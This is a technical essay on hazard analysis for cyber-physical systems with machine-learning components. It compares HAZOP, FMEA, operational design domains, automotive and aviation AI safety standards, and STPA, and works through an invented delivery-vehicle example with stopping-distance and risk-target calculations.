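# Safety and Assurance Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine-Learning Components: Methods Beyond HAZOP and FMEA

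## Learned components and the limits of HAZOP and FMEA

A learning-enabled cyber-physical system uses software to control a physical process and has at least one component that learned its behaviour from data. Examples include cars with driver assistance, delivery robots, inspection drones and some industrial plants. The learned component often handles perception, turning signals from cameras or other sensors into descriptions of the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, 20 m ahead".

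Two especially common methods for analysing the safety of cyber-physical systems with machine-learning components come from older branches of engineering. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of experts examines how each part of a design could depart from its intended behaviour. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences up through the system. Both methods suit components with a specified function that can deviate or fail, such as a pump or a relay, but a learned component only partly fits this description.

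### From the sensor to the street

According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a typical autonomous machine consists of sensors, decision and control logic, communications and actuators. The learned component is usually near the front of this chain. It comprises the trained model and the processing of its inputs and outputs, such as the confidence threshold below which the software discards a detection.

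Suppose low sun washes out the contrast between a pedestrian's coat and the road. The model's score for "pedestrian" drops below the threshold, so the controller receives a list of objects with no pedestrian in it. The list arrives on time and in the right format, and an empty street would produce the same one, so the controller maintains the vehicle's speed. No part has broken, and no error message appears. This is a perception error, a difference between what the system reports about its surroundings and what is there.

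Real systems have longer chains of components. The National Academies show a vehicle architecture in which eight separate vision components send their outputs to modules for data fusion and localisation. Those modules may also be trained, so one learned component can receive another's mistake as input.

Whether a perception error does any harm depends on speed, distance and time. A small delivery vehicle will serve as the example from here on, and all its figures are invented. It drives at 10 m/s. A learned camera detector searches for pedestrians 10 times a second. Braking starts 0.5 s after a detection, at 5 m/s². The stopping distance is the distance covered before the brakes act plus the braking distance:

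10 m/s × 0.5 s + (10 m/s)² / (2 × 5 m/s²) = 5 m + 10 m = 15 m

If a pedestrian standing in the vehicle's path becomes visible at 25 m, the vehicle has 10 m to spare, which it covers in 1 s. The detector processes about 10 frames in that second, and each missed frame uses up 1 m of this margin. It can miss the pedestrian in the first nine frames and still prevent a collision by detecting them in the tenth. If the first detection comes after 1.5 s, the pedestrian is 10 m away and the vehicle hits them at about 7 m/s. If it comes after 2 s, the vehicle hits them at the full 10 m/s.

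A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm when the surroundings are unfavourable. Here, the hazard is that the vehicle is driving towards a pedestrian who is closer than its stopping distance. Per-frame accuracy does not measure how often the vehicle enters that state, because it counts ten scattered misses the same as ten consecutive ones.

### HAZOP: deviations from intent

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) traces it to work by Lawley in 1974 and describes the procedure in four steps. The organisers first set the scope and gather a team of specialists. The team then divides the system into nodes, each representing an operational function, and draws the flows between them. Next, it looks for deviations by combining an attribute of a node with a guide word such as "no", "more",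 "less", "part of" or "other than". For a pipe, the attribute "flow" and the guide word "no" give "no flow", which a stopped pump could cause. Finally, the team records the causes, consequences and mitigations of each deviation that matters.

The international standard for HAZOP, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), describes the examination session as the method's characteristic feature. In the session, a study leader guides people from several disciplines through every relevant part of the design, with guide words meant to stimulate their imagination. The standard's worked examples extend well beyond chemistry and include an automatic train protection system.

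One row for the delivery vehicle could look like this:

| Node | Attribute | Guide word | Deviation | Causes | Consequence | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link from camera detector to brake controller | Pedestrian report | No | No report while a pedestrian stands in the path | Camera delivers no image; low sun hides the pedestrian from the model | Vehicle comes closer than 15 m without a detection and hits the pedestrian | Check for blank images; lower speed in poor visibility |

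The guide word "late" gives a second row. Here the team can quantify the deviation, because the stopping calculation shows that a report more than 1 s late is hazardous.

Of the two causes in the table, anyone with the wiring diagram can find the dead camera, but the team will list low sun only if someone present happens to think of it. Qi and colleagues' example of an underwater vehicle that finds its dock by camera shows the same difference. For the flow from camera to classifier, they record "no data from sensor" as a cause, with an acoustic guidance system and a check for blank images among the remedies. They also record misclassification as a cause, but some of its remedies depend on how engineers trained and built the model, and the system-level diagram has no nodes for training or model design.

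### FMEA: from the part upwards

FMEA works in the other direction, starting from each possible single failure to find its effects. *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Lindsey, 2024), a handbook for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, defines a failure mode as the manner or observable state of a failure, and a failure effect as its consequence for the operation, function or status of an item. Analysts record effects at the local level, at the next level up and for the whole system.

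*Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German automotive association VDA, sets out the seven steps that the car industry follows. The team plans the analysis, records the system's structure, assigns functions to its elements, derives malfunctions, rates the risks, reduces them and documents the result. The fourth step depends on the third, because the team derives the malfunctions from the assigned functions.

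For the rating, the team gives each failure mode three numbers. Severity (S) stands for the seriousness of the effect and occurrence (O) for its likelihood. Detection (D) stands for how well the design or process would catch the failure, and by the usual convention a high number means that it would probably slip through. NASA defines the risk priority number (RPN) as the product of the three:

RPN = S × O × D

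Lindsey's scales run from 1 to 5, so the highest possible product is 125; other industries use 1 to 10. With invented ratings on the shorter scale, the detector's row might read:

| Item | Failure mode | Cause | Effects: local / vehicle / street | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector | No pedestrian reported within 1 s of one becoming visible | Low contrast in the image | Object list lacks the pedestrian / no timely braking command / collision | 5 | 2 | 5 | 50 |

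Detection gets the worst rating because no onboard check detects the miss. A dead camera might have the same severity and occurrence, but a check for blank images detects it immediately, so its detection rating is 1 and its RPN is 10. It is sensible that the miss ranks higher, because the silent failure deserves attention first.

The product is still a crude measure. Multiplying ratings treats them as measurements, and a rare failure that nobody can detect (5 × 2 × 5) scores as high as a frequent one that is fairly easy to detect (5 × 5 × 2). Relyence's *FMEA Risk Assessment White Paper* (2020), a vendor's document, lists two alternatives, the Action Priority of the current automotive handbook and the criticality measure of an American military standard. Neither solves the problems described below, which arise before the ratings are multiplied.

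### Four assumptions that weaken

HAZOP and FMEA both need a specified function for each part. VDA requires a functional architecture or a detailed design before analysts apply HAZOP to software. The detector as a whole has a specified function, "report every pedestrian in the path", but no document defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The National Academies describe a learned component's specification as its set of training examples. That specification is incomplete because nobody can collect an example for every possible input, so engineers have to rely on the model behaving smoothly between the examples. The HAZOP team can therefore name a deviation at the component's boundary, but has no design intent to analyze inside the component.

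HAZOP and FMEA also work best when a team can list the ways a component can fail. A relay, for example, can stick open or closed. The detector's failure mode is also easy to state, but it matters more to list its triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a weakness of the detector into hazardous behaviour, and there is no clear point at which that list is complete. The National Academies cite a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for bears. No reviewer who read its requirements would have entered "bear without snow" in a worksheet. VDA acknowledge that FMEA does not cover risks from undetected, unspecified or unmodelled states. The danger is that a finished worksheet looks complete even though it omits these risks.

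Failure rates are also a problem. According to VDA, analysts have reliable rates for hardware but rely mostly on assumptions and experience for software. Testing a learned component does yield an error rate, but that rate depends on the mix of images in the test as well as on the detector. Suppose the team based its occurrence rating of 2 on daytime images, and the operator then moves deliveries to dusk. If the rating should now be 4, the RPN doubles to 100, although nobody has changed the vehicle.

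The unit of exposure can also mislead. Lindsey treats failure modes with a likelihood of 0.1% or less as non-credible and gives them an occurrence rating of 0. That may be reasonable for a space mission. If the same threshold were applied to each encounter with a pedestrian, it would exclude a miss that happens about once a week in a vehicle with a thousand encounters a week.

The final assumption is that harm starts with a fault. According to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), HAZOP rests on the theory that deviations from design or operating intentions cause risk events. In the low-sun case, every part works as designed, but the vehicle has a functional insufficiency, which is a gap in specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing is broken. The car industry has a separate standard for such cases,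 ISO 21448.

HAZOP can record a missed pedestrian as a deviation from the intent to report pedestrians, as the table above shows. The resulting row has the right consequence, but finding the causes depends on what the team happens to remember.

### What the two methods still do well

Qi and colleagues write that the new characteristics of machine learning make conventional methods, including HAZOP, obsolete. But their own proposal largely follows ordinary HAZOP at the system level, and adds layers for the training process and the inside of the model. VDA, whose scope explicitly includes AI models, rates both HAZOP and FMEA as suitable for software-based functions, though it criticizes the latest FMEA for methodological limitations in dealing with software risks.

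Most of the delivery vehicle is still hardware. Its camera can lose power, a connector can corrode and a brake actuator can jam. FMEA is the natural tool for all of these faults. According to Lindsey, its benefits include exposing single-point failures, which no redundancy or alternative procedure compensates for, and verifying whether redundancy works. Single-point failures can also disable learned components. If the vehicle uses the same camera to find pedestrians and to judge whether fog has made driving unsafe, one smeared lens disables both functions, and an FMEA that traces the effects of the lens fault upwards will show this.

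HAZOP is valuable mainly because the person who trained the detector and the person who designed the brakes meet and go through the links one by one. Someone may then ask how late a detection can come, and discover that nobody has told the training team about the 1 s limit. VDA warns that the quality of the result depends on who attends, and advises against using HAZOP alone for complex systems.

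### Three tests of coverage

An assessor can judge what a method adds for learned components by checking how it handles perception errors, distribution shift and security threats. HAZOP and FMEA offer limited help with each.

A method should help analysts find the circumstances in which the system misperceives its surroundings and work out which of those errors lead to harm. The National Academies expect that such errors will always remain. The visual signal can be ambiguous, especially at a distance or in bad weather; training data have gaps and wrong labels; and learning methods tend to favour common cases over rare ones. HAZOP and FMEA can record "pedestrian missed" and its consequence, but they contain no procedure for finding out when the detector misses a pedestrian or for how many consecutive frames.

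Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system encounters in operation and the data used to train and test it. It takes several forms, all of which can make earlier test results unreliable. For example, if the delivery vehicle's detector was trained on summer streets, it will encounter heavy coats, umbrellas and early dusk in winter. To address distribution shift, a method should lead analysts to ask which changes would invalidate their results and give the operator a way to notice those changes. A HAZOP team can list winter clothing as a cause, but only if someone thinks of it, and nothing in an FMEA worksheet shows when shift has made it out of date.

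A security threat is a possible deliberate act against the system, its data or its training. The National Academies report that stickers and similar modifications have fooled vision systems in the real world, and that on an established benchmark the best models classify not much more than 70% of images correctly under attack. A method passes this test if it makes analysts consider such acts systematically and connect them to physical harm. Guide words can help analysts find threats. In a HAZOP that VDA published for a door-opener app, the deviation "wrong signal sent" lists both tampering and a software bug as possible causes. But occurrence ratings are poorly suited to attacks because they express how often a condition arises by itself, and an attacker who has found a sticker that makes a vision system miss pedestrians can choose where and when to place it.

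## Defining the system, its operating conditions and the risks to analyse

Before a team can search for hazards, it has to draw a boundary around the system, state the conditions in which the system may operate, list the losses to prevent and set a limit on acceptable risk. An omission at this stage is hard to spot afterwards, because all the later worksheets start from these decisions.

### Where the vehicle ends

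The system boundary should enclose whatever can change how the delivery vehicle moves. The camera, detector, brake controller and brakes clearly belong inside. The vehicle also depends on a street map, a remote operator who can stop and restart it, and a server that collects images from the fleet so engineers can look for pedestrians the detector missed.

The team should put the server inside the system boundary, because if a learned model there picks the images that engineers review, a poor selection can hide a weakness of the detector for months. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI elements in series-production road vehicles and their interactions with AI elements outside the vehicle that can affect safety, for instance by detecting objects for the vehicle or monitoring it in the field. It does not cover how to develop those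 outside elements, such as the server's model, though ISO offers the document as a reference where they have no guidance of their own.

### The ODD as a working document

The operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, in which the driver may look away but must take over on request. Its simplified example is a system for traffic jams on German highways that works at up to 60 km/h, by day and night and in tunnels, but not in rain or at construction sites. When the jam resolves, the system hands over to the driver. If the driver does not respond, the car stops in its lane.

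That last rule is easy to forget. A limit is useful only if the vehicle can notice that it has reached it and has something safe to do next, and the delivery vehicle has no driver to hand over to. Part of its ODD might look like this, with invented values:

| Condition | Limit | How the vehicle checks | Response at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Mapped residential streets | Satellite position and map | Stop at the kerb, call the operator |
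| Light | Sunrise to sunset, including low sun | Clock and position | Return to the depot before sunset |
| View | Pedestrians in the path visible from 25 m | Known blind spots on the map, fog estimate from the camera | Slow down |
| Road surface | Brakes achieve at least 5 m/s² | Rain sensor and surface classifier | Slow down or stop |

A looser version could read "residential streets in good weather". The training team could then collect its images on sunny days and the brake engineers could test on dry asphalt, and both would have complied. Now suppose the sky clears after a shower. The weather is good, but on the wet road the brakes achieve only 2.5 m/s². The stopping distance becomes:

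10 m/s × 0.5 s + (10 m/s)² / (2 × 2.5 m/s²) = 5 m + 20 m = 25 m

On a wet road, stopping takes the whole distance at which the pedestrian becomes visible. The detector performs as well as before, but it no longer has 1 s to spare for missed frames. A later analysis will probably overlook this problem, because the stated operating conditions neither included nor excluded wet roads. Werling and colleagues give a similar example with potholes. If the definition of the driving function does not require the car to adapt its speed to a bad road surface, an analysis under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, will not assess malfunctions related to potholes and will produce no safety requirement for them.

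A precise ODD has a drawback, since each limit is another condition the vehicle must detect. If the ODD excludes wet roads and the surface classifier labels a wet road as dry, the vehicle leaves its ODD without detecting that it has done so.

The document also needs version numbers. If the operator wants to extend deliveries into dusk, the "Light" row has to change, and the team can use the version numbers to look up which datasets, tests and risk ratings relied on the old row.

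### Losses and acceptable risk

For the delivery vehicle, the team might list four losses:

- L1: death or injury of a pedestrian or cyclist
- L2: death or injury of someone in another vehicle
- L3: damage to other people's property
- L4: delay to an emergency vehicle

The list includes L2 and L4 because stopping can also cause harm. If the delivery vehicle brakes for a pedestrian who is not there, a car may run into the back of it, and a stationary vehicle can block an ambulance. A team that listed only L1 would have little reason to avoid setting the detector's confidence threshold so low that the vehicle brakes for shadows.

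To find the events that lead to these losses, Werling and colleagues pair traffic scenarios with undesired vehicle behaviours. They first consider only the scenario features that affect the consequences, which greatly reduces the number of scenarios. Rain, for example, makes weak braking more likely, but in their model it does not change what happens in the collision, so they leave it for a later stage. They know of no approach that can claim to find every hazardous scenario.

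The limit on risk needs a principle behind it. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, name four in common use. A new system should be at least as good overall as the one it replaces, reduce risk on balance, keep risk as low as reasonably practicable, or add very little to natural mortality. Werling and colleagues turn the second, known as positive risk balance, into an inequality:

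k × λ(system) < λ(human)

Here λ is the average number of injuries of a given severity per hour of driving, and k is a safety factor greater than 1. In the example, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in 10⁹ hours, so the human rate for "severe or worse" is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The system must pass the test at each level of severity.

Suppose human drivers of delivery vans cause 2 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour on these streets, and the company chooses k = 2. The vehicle must then cause fewer than 1 × 10⁻⁷ such injuries per hour, or one in ten million hours.

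The result depends heavily on which human drivers the company compares the vehicle with. Werling and colleagues note that a narrower ODD can make the criterion stricter, because people may have fewer accidents there. The fair comparison for the delivery vehicle is human-driven vans on the same streets in daylight. The inequality also groups injuries by severity but not by who suffers them, so a system could pass while injuring more pedestrians if it injured fewer people in cars. A separate limit for L1 would prevent that.

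### Four standards for the causes of one collision

At vehicle level, the cause of a dangerous behaviour does not yet matter. Werling and colleagues note that a software bug, a flipped memory bit and a classification error can all lead to the same needless braking. The road-vehicle standards nevertheless divide the work by cause, because different causes need different remedies.

| Standard | Causes | Example in the delivery vehicle |
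|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic hardware and software | The camera loses power |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse | Low sun hides a pedestrian from the detector |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors and insufficient outputs of AI elements | The training data contain no images with low sun |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity threats | Someone tampers with a model update |

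The rows overlap, as the low-sun example shows. ISO 21448 covers the vehicle's hazardous behaviour and the circumstances that trigger it, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers the learned component in more detail. According to ISO, ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 for their insufficiencies. It can also apply where ISO 21448 does not. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise performance, which does not have to interpret its surroundings.

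ISO sells the full text of ISO/PAS 8800, but the public introduction, scope and table of contents outline its causal model. The model consists of a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root causes and a classification of errors by their safety impact. Developers use it to understand where functional insufficiencies come from and to derive safety requirements and countermeasures. The chain ends in undesired vehicle behaviour, which results from an AI element's insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors. It starts with root causes, which may lie in the safety requirements for the AI, in its datasets or in the design of the AI model, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025).

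In the low-sun case, the chain could start with a dataset requirement that omits low sun. The dataset then lacks such images, the trained model misses the pedestrian, and the vehicle does not brake in time. A team that stops at "the detector missed a pedestrian" may lower the detection threshold, but tracing the chain back to the dataset requirement gives it a better remedy, which is to require images with low sun.

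The specification's clause on safety analysis covers both test results and analysis techniques. Skoglund and colleagues explain that when a test reveals an error, the team estimates its effect on safety, looks for the root cause and then chooses measures to prevent, detect or control it. Abbaspour and colleagues list techniques that suit AI models, including HAZOP, FMEA, fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which is used to find unsafe commands in a control structure. Engineers can therefore keep using familiar methods, but they have to apply them to new objects.

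The dataset is one of those objects, and ISO/PAS 8800 includes a separate safety analysis for it. *Output Type Before Quality* (2026), which maps the standards clause by clause, links the tracing of triggering conditions and insufficiencies in ISO 21448 to the tracing of dataset requirements in ISO/PAS 8800. For example, a team that finds low sun is a problem should be able to point to a requirement for low-sun images and to the images that satisfy it.

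### The division applied to a battery

Skoglund and colleagues applied the division to a learned component that estimates an electric car's battery charge. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and in extreme cases go into thermal runaway. They left out ISO 21448 because the estimator has no complex sensors such as cameras. They used ISO/PAS 8800 for the neural network and ISO 26262 for the complete vehicle function and everything in it that is not an AI model, including conventional input processing.

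A simple monitor without AI sits between the two. It uses voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate. Engineers can develop the monitor to a high level of integrity with familiar methods and assign it the critical safety requirements. This works only if the monitor can intervene in every dangerous failure of the network. Otherwise, the network must still meet some safety requirements itself.

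The researchers then fixed single bits of the network's inputs at 0 or 1 and measured how much its estimates changed. Faults in the voltage signal caused the largest errors and faults in temperature the smallest, even though fixing a bit at 0 distorted the temperature data more than it distorted the other inputs. An engineer who ranked the faults by how much they distorted the data would therefore have misjudged which ones affected the estimates most.

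The experiment was small, using an existing network suited to data recorded at 25 °C and six mixed discharge cycles for training. It included no charging, although overcharging is the main concern, and left testing of the monitor itself for future work. The study is more convincing as an example of how to split responsibilities, although this is harder to do for the delivery vehicle. Voltage and temperature indicate danger in the battery fairly directly, but no equally simple signal shows that a camera has missed a pedestrian, and the vehicle also needs ISO 21448.

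### Components with a low rating

ISO 26262 rates a hazardous event by severity (S), exposure to the situation in which it could happen (E) and controllability (C), where a high C means that people can hardly prevent the harm. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, or "QM" (quality management) if normal quality processes suffice. For events rated at least S1, E1 and C1, adding the three numbers reproduces the standard's table. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM.

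Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm argue that QM components that use AI for perception are relevant to safety, though developers sometimes conclude that QM components are not. Their example is a Level 2 system, in which the driver remains responsible but may take their hands off the wheel on suitable highways. A perception component wrongly locates the car on a highway when it is on a similar road nearby. The system offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

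The researchers rated this event S2, E2 and C2, on the grounds that the driver is responsible for using the feature only within its ODD. The ratings add up to 6, which corresponds to QM. Under ISO 21448, they considered only severity and controllability. Both were above zero, so they had to assess the remaining risk. For the example, they assumed it was too high and added a requirement for diverse ways of sensing whether the car is inside its ODD.

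The logical point generalises well, because low exposure can lower a rating to QM under ISO 26262 but does not exempt an event from assessment under ISO 21448. The paper does not establish how often such components are dangerous. It has one worked example and no field data, and it assumes the decisive step, that the risk is unacceptable.

The component's QM rating in the example would also have been ASIL A if either exposure had been rated E3 or controllability C3. Abbaspour and colleagues say that hands-off drivers may not know the conditions for safe activation, which would be a good reason to choose C3.

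Werling and colleagues accept a less strict approach for systems up to Level 2. For a lane-keeping system, they limit the steering force so that the driver can correct any remaining error. Drifting out of the lane is then rated QM, but ISO 21448 still leads to a target for the whole vehicle, such as one failure per 1,000 hours, which engineers can check on the road. They think this stops working from Level 3 onwards, where the driver is no longer a dependable fallback. Neither paper supports using a QM rating as a reason to skip the ISO 21448 analysis.

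The delivery vehicle has no driver, so the team would usually choose C3. An event with severity S2 is then rated QM only at the lowest exposure, and the pedestrian detector is unlikely to qualify for that rating. The surface classifier is easier to overlook. Suppose the company first bought it to plan routes and rated it QM for that purpose. Its output now determines whether the vehicle may drive at 10 m/s, and a mistake on a wet road uses up the entire safety margin. Before the team drops a learned component from the analysis, it should check what else in the vehicle relies on the component's output.

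### Who sets the component's target

Werling and colleagues' more basic criticism is that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the vehicle's risk limit into targets that engineers can verify for the AI component. ISO 21448 suggests such a breakdown for Level 3 and above but, in their view, is vague about how to do it. They are proposing their own framework, so they have an interest in finding a gap. But ISO's introduction supports them on the division of labour, because it leaves hazard and risk analysis to vehicle-level engineering, outside the specification.

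Abbaspour and colleagues require their ODD detector to classify at least 99% of cases correctly and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also produce a confidence score at least five times a second, which is 180,000 scores in ten hours. If each score counts as a classification, the 99% requirement permits 1,800 errors in that time, while the false-classification limit permits one. They offer the requirements only as a proof of concept and did not calculate either limit on errors from an acceptable rate of injuries.

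For the delivery vehicle, the team can start with a formula from Werling and colleagues for situations that arise suddenly:

injury rate = λ(s) × p(b) × p(c) × p(i)

λ(s) is the rate at which the situation occurs and p(b) the probability that the vehicle behaves dangerously in it. p(c) is the probability that a collision follows, and p(i) the probability that the collision causes the injury. Suppose the team reserves half of its limit, 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, for pedestrians who are standing in the path when they become visible at 25 m. This happens once in ten hours. A late reaction leads to a collision in half of the cases, and one collision in five causes a severe or fatal injury. Then:

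p(b) < 5 × 10⁻⁸ / (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2) = 5 × 10⁻⁶

To meet its target, the vehicle can react too late in at most one in 200,000 such encounters. This limit covers the detector, the brake controller and the brakes combined. The detector's share is a rate per encounter, so the training team cannot simply use it as a per-frame error rate. ISO/PAS 8800 becomes much more useful once someone has divided the limit among the components and translated the detector's share into a target for training.

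### Aviation and cross-industry guidance

Developers of drones and industrial robots have less settled guidance. As of October 2026, the main aviation documents are still proposals or drafts. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published proposed specifications for AI trustworthiness in November 2025 and a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The new issue extends the paper's scope to advanced automation with little or no human intervention, which would include a delivery drone that flies itself. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second rule proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

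ED-324/ARP6983, the industry standard for machine learning in aircraft and ground systems, is behind schedule. SAE International and EUROCAE aimed to publish it in June 2026, according to their August presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, which covers all industries, is also unfinished. It will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples, and builds on a technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The comment period for the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed in April 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 has been published, but ISO lists it as due for revision.

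The documents require different things of developers. ISO/PAS 8800 centres on a project-specific argument that the AI elements in a vehicle are safe enough. EASA looks for evidence that the system performs its intended function within a declared operational domain, and also covers explanations for users, the role of the human operator and ethics. ED-324/ARP6983 concentrates on the development and assurance process behind a certified product. TS 22440 works alongside an industry's existing functional safety standards. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the requirements in TS 22440 cover AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against a system using AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions.

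## System-level hazard analysis with STPA and FRAM

Once the team has settled the boundary, the ODD and the losses, it can work out how the delivery vehicle could cause those losses. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the losses and works downwards. It treats safety as a control problem, so the team tries to find out how a person or software could give a command that is wrong for the situation.

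An accident can happen even when every part works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft with very sensitive sensors on its legs to detect touchdown. Unfolding the legs also triggered these sensors. This was expected, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the software shut down the descent engines 40 m above the ground.

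In an introduction to the method, Thomas (2024) traces this kind of crash around a control loop. The signal from the legs changes the computer's process model, the information a controller holds about what it controls. The process model then shows the spacecraft on the ground, so the computer disables the thrusters. A camera detector that misses a pedestrian in low sun affects a brake controller in much the same way.

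### From losses to constraints

The previous section listed four losses: injury to a pedestrian or cyclist (L1), injury to someone in another vehicle (L2), damage to property (L3) and delay to an emergency vehicle (L4). The team now writes down the hazards that could lead to them:

- H1: The vehicle is driving towards a pedestrian or cyclist who is closer than its stopping distance [L1]
- H2: The vehicle slows more sharply than the traffic behind it can [L2]
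- H3: The vehicle is standing where it blocks the street [L4]
- H4: The vehicle is driving outside its mapped lane [L1, L2, L3]

"The detector misses a pedestrian" does not belong on the hazard list, because it names a component and a cause. Leveson and Thomas warn that such entries make it easy to overlook other causes later. Here, the team might forget that a late braking command also leads to H1. "The vehicle is moving" does not belong either, since the vehicle has to move to deliver anything. Leveson and Thomas suggest no more than about seven to ten hazards and advise against using the word "unsafe" in them, because the list should define what unsafe means.

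The team turns each hazard into a safety constraint by inverting it. H1 becomes "the vehicle must stay further from pedestrians and cyclists in its path than its stopping distance". A constraint can also cover the case where the hazard has already occurred, as in "if a pedestrian is closer than the stopping distance, the vehicle must detect this and reduce its speed as much as possible". Neither constraint requires a camera, so at this stage the engineers could still meet them with radar or a lower vehicle speed.

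### The control structure

The second step is to draw who or what controls what. Commands point downwards in the drawing and feedback points upwards, so controllers with more authority are higher up. The drawing shows functions, not wiring, and an arrow only means that a command can be sent. Whether anybody obeys it is a question for later steps. For part of the delivery vehicle, the drawing contains the following:

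| Controller | Commands | Acts on | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Stop, restart | Brake controller | Video, vehicle status | Whether the path is clear |
| Brake controller | Brake | Brakes | Object list from the detector, road surface label, wheel speed | Where pedestrians are, how well the road grips, how fast the vehicle is moving |
| Training team | Release a model, change the detection threshold | Detector | Images that the fleet server selects | How often and in what conditions the detector misses pedestrians |

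Leveson and Thomas derive the feedback each controller needs from its responsibilities. The brake controller is responsible for stopping for pedestrians, so its process model must contain the position of any pedestrian in the path, which the object list supplies. The model must also contain whether the detector currently has a clear view of the road, but the team finds that nothing supplies this information. The controller therefore cannot tell whether the street is empty or the detector is blinded.

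The training team appears in the table because it can change the vehicle's behaviour without working on the vehicle itself. Its work needs a more detailed analysis than one row allows, and DeepSTPA and UniSTPA, described in the next section, extend STPA to provide one.

### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

In the third step, the team takes each command in turn and considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. The results are called unsafe control actions (UCAs). For "brake", there is at least one of each type:

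| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | UCA-1: The brake controller does not command braking when the vehicle approaches a pedestrian standing in its path | H1 |
| Provided | UCA-2: The brake controller commands full braking when the path is clear and a car is following closely | H2 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | UCA-3: The brake controller commands braking more than 1 s after a pedestrian standing in the path becomes visible at 25 m | H1 |
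| Stopped too soon or applied too long | UCA-4: The brake controller ends braking when the vehicle is still moving towards a pedestrian in its path | H1 |

Each entry names a source, a type, a command, a context and a hazard. The context takes the most thought. For example, "the controller does not brake" is true for almost all of a normal delivery and is dangerous only when someone is in the way.

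Every UCA gives another constraint. For UCA-3, the brake controller must command braking within 1 s of the pedestrian becoming visible. Because this constraint has a numerical limit, a reason and a responsible controller, the team can pass it on to the people who train the detector. The 1 s limit holds only on a dry road, so for wet roads the team has to add a constraint that makes the vehicle slow down beforehand.

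### A loss scenario without a fault

In the fourth step, the analyst explains how the hazards could occur. Leveson and Thomas distinguish scenarios in which a controller gives an unsafe command from scenarios in which it gives a safe one that is not carried out properly. A controller may give an unsafe command because of its own logic or the information it receives. A safe command may not reach the brakes, or it may reach them but slow the vehicle too little because the road is icy.

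For UCA-4, suppose the brake controller deletes an object from its process model when the detector has not reported it for three consecutive frames. The engineers added this rule because the detector sometimes briefly reports a shadow as an object, and without the rule the vehicle would stay stopped in the street after the report ended. But the detector's specification allows occasional short gaps in detection.

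The detector reports a pedestrian 20 m ahead. The vehicle covers 5 m before the brakes act and another 7.5 m during the first second of braking. It is now driving at 5 m/s and the pedestrian is 7.5 m away. She has bent down to pick up a bag, and her score has been below the detection threshold for three frames. The controller deletes her, its process model shows a clear path, and it releases the brakes. From this speed, the vehicle needs the following distance to stop:

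5 m/s × 0.5 s + (5 m/s)² / (2 × 5 m/s²) = 2.5 m + 2.5 m = 5 m

That leaves 2.5 m, or half a second of travel. If the detector reports her again within half a second of the release, the vehicle stops in time. If it takes a full second, the vehicle hits her at 5 m/s, just as the brakes begin to act.

The detector, the controller and the brakes all met their specifications. The mistake is in combining two reasonable rules, one that tolerates short gaps and one that interprets a short gap as an empty road. A suitable constraint is that the controller must not end braking merely because a pedestrian has disappeared from the object list. It could instead brake to a standstill, but it would then also stop completely for some shadows, which makes H2 and H3 more likely. The team has to weigh that against the risk of ending braking too early. It can also ask the training team for more images of people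 crouching.

### Where STPA analyses go wrong

A common mistake is to leave the control structure too coarse. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with an abstract drawing and adding sensors only when the team builds scenarios. This keeps the early work manageable, but a team under time pressure may never come back to the drawing. Suppose it shows a box called "vehicle automation" with an arrow from "camera". The team will think of a broken camera but probably not of the crouching pedestrian, because the box hides the detector, its threshold and the three-frame rule. Before the team moves on to scenarios, an assessor should check that the drawing shows every learned component under its own name, together with whatever uses its output and whoever can change it.

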